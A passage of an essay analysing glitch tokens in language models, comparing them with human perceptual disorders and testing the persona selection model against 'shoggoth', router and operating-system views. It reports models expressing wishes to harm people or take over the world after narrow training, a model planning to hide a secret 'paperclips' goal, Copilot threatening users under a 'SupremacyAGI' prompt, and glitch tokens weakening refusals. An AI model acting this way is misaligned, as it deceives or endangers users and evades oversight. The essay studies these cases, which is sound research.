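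Missing input alone doesn't cause the denial. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost their sight see elaborate images of strangers or buildings, but they know the images aren't real. The woman's denial lasted through her rehabilitation. A model's claims don't persist like this, and davinci-instruct-beta could produce an insult to the user on one run and a claim of ignorance on the next.

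### The telegraph clerk

A thought experiment can combine features that no patient has. In this one, a telegraph company sends every word as a code number. The company compiles a codebook of 50,000 entries from an archive of old telegrams. A new clerk learns the code by following live traffic for years, guessing each next number and checking his guess. Number 43,453 stands for a racehorse whose name appeared often in the archive, but the horse died before the clerk was hired and no one has mentioned it since. Then a customer sends a telegram that means "Please repeat 43,453".

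This reproduces separate installation for the same reason as in a language model, because one collection of text supplied the codebook and another trained the clerk. But the clerk can copy the five digits without knowing what they mean. To leave him no digits to copy, the company replaces the numbers with a board of 50,000 unlabelled lamps and a keyboard of 50,000 unlabelled keys in a different order. Now he can repeat a word only if he has learned which key matches its lamp. If the customer can't send the horse's name in any other form, the clerk has no fallback.

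He would still notice the gap. He has watched the board for years and has never seen that lamp light up, so he would probably call a supervisor. The company could hide his confusion from customers by making him press a key immediately every time, choosing whatever usually comes next in the traffic. He might then send "say again", or the name of a different horse. The customer would get a fluent reply, perhaps with no sign of trouble, but the clerk would know he had guessed.

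The unused tokens of a tied model share a direction, which the model could in principle use to recognize that a token is unfamiliar. But a token that never appeared in training also never appeared in an example where the right response was to say it was unfamiliar, so the model had no chance to learn what the direction meant. The people in the blind-spot experiments were in a somewhat similar position, since their brains held some information about the gap that they did not use when choosing.

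### Feature by feature

| Case | Indivisible input | Separate installation | No fallback | Unmarked failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown word or foreign letter | no | no | no | no |
| First sight | no | no | no | partly |
| Electrode in the visual cortex | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Blind spot | no | no | only in the laboratory | yes |
| Split brain | no | no | only in the laboratory | depends on the question |
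| Anton syndrome | no | no | partly | yes |
| Clerk with lamps | yes | yes | yes | only to the customer |

Only the examples of the electrode and the imaginary clerk involve an input that can't be divided into parts. Even so, the spot of light the electrode produces has a position, and often a shape and a colour, which the patient can describe.

Separate installation is the hardest feature of glitch tokens to find in people. A person normally gets a mental entry for a word by encountering it, so people don't have a stock of unused entries. Implants are an exception, but the ones doctors have tried rely on brain tissue that has its own map.

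In most of the human cases, the experiment removes the fallback. Researchers flash a picture briefly to one side or use special glasses to block one eye. In daily life people can look again or reach out a hand. The woman with Anton syndrome did this at meals, although what she learned by touch didn't change her mind about her sight.

Glitch-token failures have some human parallel, because people commonly make mistakes without noticing. Healthy people trust stripes that their brains have filled in over stripes they can see, and some patients describe things they can't see at all, so a fluent wrong answer is not in itself a sign of an alien mind.

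The causes are much less alike. The woman who described the tie wrongly had presumably seen ties for most of her life, and the man with the shovel could probably have described a snow scene before his operation. Damage cut their speech off from information it had once been able to use, whereas the model never learned to use the token. A closer human match would be someone whose implant fed a part of the brain that had never received any input, and who couldn't tell that anything was wrong, but no such case is known.

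## What glitch tokens show about the gap between a model and its persona

Glitch tokens have a cause with no close human counterpart, and it is tempting to conclude that the friendly assistant hides an alien mind. The publisher's page for Watkins's book about his investigation, from Hachette Learning, describes a brief look inside the system and adds that "what stared back at us was both stranger and more human" than people might like to admit. Only a mind can stare back, so the image assumes what the evidence would have to prove. Written out, the argument has five steps:

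1. The behaviour has a cause that no person shares.
2. The persona doesn't explain the behaviour.
3. So the persona is not the whole system.
4. What lies outside the persona includes goals or preferences.
5. So a human-like manner is a poor guide to what the system will do.

The first premise holds up fairly well. The closest human case is stimulating the brain with an electrode, and patients can tell that the resulting sensation is odd. But an unusual cause doesn't prove much. Printers also jam for reasons that no person shares, and nobody concludes that they have alien minds. Glitch tokens seem different because the output is language with a tone, so people look for a speaker behind it. The argument therefore depends more on the second premise, and testing that premise requires a theory of what a persona does explain.

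### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer such a theory, which they call the persona selection model. According to this theory, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals then explain much of what a chatbot does. They don't claim that the idea is new, and they are unsure how complete it is.

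The main support for the persona selection model comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Training on outdated names for birds led a model to claim that the United States has 38 states. Neither result makes sense if the model learns only the task. The persona selection model predicts that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who sabotages code unasked may well be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The theory also explains why the side effect disappears when the user openly asks for insecure code, since complying is then no sign of malice.

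In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when narrow training had made the model broadly malicious. The bad behaviour became more common when they amplified the pattern and less common when they suppressed it. The pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned to represent. The direction that separates the default assistant from other roles also exists in base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

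A critic of Marks and colleagues objected that their theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed harmless after the training. The reply was that the relevant comparison is with the original model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 programmers are malicious, and that 8 of those 10 write insecure code, compared with 198 of the other 990. Of the 206 who write insecure code, 8 are malicious, or 3.9%. Most are still well-meaning, as the critic says, but the share who are malicious is almost four times the original 1%. This matches the experiments, in which broadly malicious replies were rare but more common than before the training.

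The critic admitted that the bird names are harder to explain away. The general complaint is still reasonable, because predicting a surprising result supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards does.

### Errors that no character would make

The second premise looks true, because a helpful character has no reason to answer "distribute" when a user asks for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Marks and colleagues discuss several errors of this kind. Models that are good at mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised.

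Marks and colleagues compare these errors to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The writer may want the character to be wrong, may not know the boiling point, or may have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as sending a coded message. They argue that only the coded message would count against their theory. A writer who doesn't know the boiling point is still trying to portray the character, and a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" can't portray an assistant who counts them correctly.

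They take the same view of meaningless strings that make a model behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid. They doubt that the model represents the Assistant as someone such a string would persuade. They suggest that the string instead disrupts the model that produces the Assistant's words, much as alcohol impairs a writer.

A glitch token fits this account easily, since an assistant can't repeat a word that the underlying model can't read. That failure must explain why the word was missing when ChatGPT apologized for an incomplete question. The apology itself fit the persona, since a polite assistant who saw only "What is?" should ask for more.

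The substitution "distribute" also comes from the underlying model rather than the persona, since the base model behind text-davinci-003 already produced it often. The insults are harder to attribute to one or the other, because it isn't clear that davinci-instruct-beta had a settled persona. Even ChatGPT's persona was rather thin at first. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* notes that ChatGPT's first instructions introduced "Assistant" as a large language model from OpenAI, which gave little idea of how such a character should sound.

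The weakness in Marks and colleagues' account is that it can blame almost any error on an incompetent writer. An error would count against the theory only if someone showed that it served a purpose other than portraying the persona. Random characters, the most common failure in Li and colleagues' data, show no sign of such a purpose.

With that qualification, the second premise is true of the misreading, and the third follows from it. But hardly anyone would deny that a persona is only part of the system. Marks and colleagues themselves describe cases in which the Assistant disappears. When a user asks for the same word over and over, the output can drift into text that resembles training documents. When given only the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 continued what looked like a Python program. Subliminal learning goes further than any glitch token because the substrate altered the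 persona itself when lists of numbers changed a model's favourite animal.

### From the masked shoggoth to the operating system

The main dispute is over the fourth premise. A popular image shows the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a mask that represents the assistant. In the version Marks and colleagues set out, the shoggoth has goals of its own and plays the assistant only because that serves them. They compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who could make the character demand higher pay for actors, except that the shoggoth's psychology need not be human. In extreme situations unlike its training, it might drop the mask and pursue its own goals openly.

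The view at the other end of the range, which they call the operating system view, is that the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters in the simulation. The simulator controls the Assistant only in the sense that the laws of physics control people. Developers may have added simple changes, such as a filter on sexual content, but these don't amount to goals.

The router view lies between the two and holds that a simple mechanism chooses among personas. If developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user's interest drops. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it. Alternatively, the model might simulate a whole story. A helpful assistant could then turn corrupt because that fits the plot, even if it had never planned to.

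These views have different consequences for safety. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that if the operating system view is right, fixing the problems with human feedback in training could do much to make a model well-behaved. *Hopeful hypothesis the persona jukebox* argues that the shoggoth picture is very vague about what is behind the mask. This vagueness matters here because a view that allows the creature to want anything can fit any strange reply.

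### What each view predicts for an unreadable token

An unreadable token is about as unlike ordinary training data as an input can be, so if the persona is a mask, such a token ought to be a good chance to see behind it. The predictions below are extrapolations, because none of the views specifically covers unreadable tokens.

| View | Likely response to an unreadable token | How well the replies fit |
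|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | Replies that serve the same hidden goals across tokens, wordings and runs | Poorly, since small changes of wording produced quite different replies |
| Router | A switch to another coherent character | Possible for the insults, but most replies are too short to tell |
| Simulated story | A line that suits the scene in the rest of the request | Well for the insults and security notices |
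| Operating system | The current character responds as if a word were missing or different | Well for ChatGPT's apologies and substitutions |

Later models fit the operating system view even better. When Martin Fell, a commenter on LessWrong, put " ForCanBeConverted" into requests for stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still acted as the usual assistant and tended to write fairly formulaic stories with an ordinary word in place of the token.

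None of this rules out a shoggoth, which might have reasons to stay hidden even when it receives an unreadable token. But its replies would then look like those of a faulty simulator. If a shoggoth and a faulty simulator are equally likely to produce a strange reply, seeing that reply doesn't change the odds between them.

The same models that wrote about tyrants and plans for world domination for " petertodd" wrote about compassionate goddesses for " Leilan". The " petertodd" writing looks the most like a hidden agenda, but anyone who takes it as evidence of the model's own goals needs a reason not to take the " Leilan" writing the same way.

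### Whether an untrained token can reveal a goal

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. Training can produce all of this, because it strengthens whatever leads to better predictions or higher scores. But training has put no such pressure on the embedding of a token that never appeared in it. At most, it has made the token less likely as an output, which couldn't have put a goal into the embedding.

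Training did shape the layers that process the embedding, so an unfamiliar input could in principle reveal something they learned that ordinary inputs don't. The untrained token therefore neither refutes nor supports the fourth premise. Support would have to come from the replies, and a one-line insult that disappears when the user changes the quotation marks doesn't show any reasoning about consequences.

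Even a model's explicit confession may reveal little about the model. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model gave the goal as "making paperclips" and planned how to hide it. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about an AI that takes over the world, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal. The model had apparently filled in the secret that an AI in a story would have. Gloomy sentences about a world of madness may likewise reveal little about the model that produced them.

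An experiment without glitch tokens provides far better evidence for the fourth premise. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, a probability problem about dice and a request for help with mass poisoning. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

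The model was writing the user's part, so something like a preference was affecting text outside the Assistant's lines. A shoggoth with its own preferences could explain this, but these preferences match the Assistant's. The operating system view can explain it as leakage, in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

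Goals outside any persona are possible. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so their goal-directed play can't have come from simulating people. Marks and colleagues think that much larger amounts of later training could lead to more goal-directed behavior of this kind in language models. In the discussion of their essay, they add that a tendency to seek power could arise either in a persona or outside it, and that the two are hard to tell apart on current evidence.

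### Failure outside the training data

The argument is much stronger without its fourth premise. The LessWrong reviewer who contrasted glitch tokens with restored sight calls them a good demonstration of how alien a model can seem out of distribution (on inputs unlike those in its training). In ordinary use, people easily start to think of the model as human-like, but then, in the reviewer's words, "the mask slips" and something odd shows underneath.

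People predict an assistant's behaviour much as they would predict a colleague's, and this usually works. Glitch tokens show that it fails for some inputs that look ordinary to the user, and the assistant's manner gives no warning. A user who expects the assistant to read "fort awesome" as a person would has no reason to expect a different answer when the space is missing. This lesson holds even if the mask metaphor is wrong to suggest a face behind the mask.

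In other famous lapses, the prompt made the bad behavior more predictable. In 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. Copilot demanded obedience and threatened users with torture and death, according to Understanding AI. The replies were alarming, but the user had practically asked Copilot to play a villain, while the name "StreamerBot" contains no such cue.

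Unreadable tokens in a request can also weaken an assistant's trained refusals, judging by earlier research that Tang and colleagues cite.

The fifth step therefore holds only for inputs that the model never learned to handle, where a human-like manner is a poor guide to its behavior. How many inputs that includes depends on what counts as unlike the training data. GPT-J had no trouble with nonsense strings made of familiar tokens, whereas a glitch token uses a part of the model that training hardly affected. An unusual moral dilemma or a new kind of job mostly combines familiar tokens in new ways, so glitch tokens are little evidence of how a model will behave in those cases.

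Some researchers worry about mesa-optimizers, models that develop goals of their own during training, and optimists sometimes dismiss the idea as science fiction. The reviewer points out that glitch tokens would have sounded like science fiction too, and seem unsurprising now only because someone has explained them. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects an idea merely because it sounds strange. But many strange ideas are false, and an oddity caused by the model's vocabulary gives no particular reason to expect hidden goals.

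*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes a related argument without glitch tokens. It accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but expects that personas won't keep a superintelligent AI safe. No training text comes from a superintelligence, so a superintelligent model would have to extrapolate how its character would think about things that no human has a concept for. Its training would also differ from the way people learn and reflect, so the essay expects it to end up with different values. One commenter replied that the model's motives would develop gradually and mostly persist. Another noted that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no kind, superintelligent example to follow. Glitch tokens can't test the essay's argument, because it is about how learned values extend to new situations and a glitch token has no learned meaning.

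### An ordinary data fault

On a deflationary view, explaining glitch tokens doesn't require a theory of minds. A few vocabulary entries, which were usernames, shop code and error logs, ended up without a usable meaning. Much of the mystery then comes from how the tokens were presented. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* records that people online were soon calling them "forbidden", "unspeakable" and "cursed", although Rumbelow and Watkins themselves mostly called them "weird tokens".

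Hubness, which doesn't depend on what the strings stand for, explains even how Rumbelow and Watkins came across them. Repairs that change only the input tokens also work, which supports this view. When Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens in natural text, the models' prediction error per byte fell by 8.4% on average. The words after a glitch token, which were identical in both versions, became 3.8% more predictable. In running text, then, a glitch token makes a model slightly worse at predicting what follows. The dramatic failures appear when a request depends entirely on that token.

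The deflationary view is right about the cause, but it doesn't explain why one badly trained name led to text about villains and another to text about goddesses. Traces of training and chance resemblances to other words may explain the difference. The view also doesn't reduce the practical risk. An ordinary fault can still cause serious harm, as when a bridge collapses because of a misprinted table, so a warning is still useful.

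### How alien the rest of the model is

A fault in a few vocabulary entries doesn't settle how human-like a model is when it works normally. Some researchers think that models and people represent meaning in largely similar ways. Their main evidence comes from experiments that use a scanner or electrodes to record volunteers' brain activity as they listen to or read a text. The researchers give the same text to a language model and use its internal numbers to predict the recordings. The predictions are much more accurate than chance. A LessWrong commenter who listed about fifteen studies in this field also mentioned unpublished results in which larger models predicted brain activity better.

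Another participant objected that the studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thought as a whole. Two systems with a similar structure can also use it differently. But the studies are evidence against the idea that everything beneath the persona is incomprehensible, and so are some failures on glitch tokens. GPT-5 confused an Abkhaz word for "population" with a word for "people", and davinci-instruct-beta answered " Skydragon" with "Dragons". Both mistakes were close to the right meaning in human terms.

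A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues proposed an opposing bet. If an alien civilisation trained a language model on its own writing, the commenter expects that the model would resemble ours more than ours resemble people, both in behaviour and internally. Both kinds of model would write whole files of code without tiring and start each session with no memory of the last. Much of the mathematics and science in their training text would also be the same.

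Another commenter doubted this, because what a network learns depends heavily on its data. A network can memorise pictures with randomly assigned labels, but what it learns carries over to new pictures only when the labels are correct. By the same reasoning, a model trained on human text should learn much that is specifically human.

Glitch tokens support the bet in one respect. If the aliens also built their vocabulary by merging frequent pairs and then trained their model on different text, it would have glitch tokens too. The strings would come from alien forums and error logs, and the aliens themselves would presumably have no trouble repeating them.
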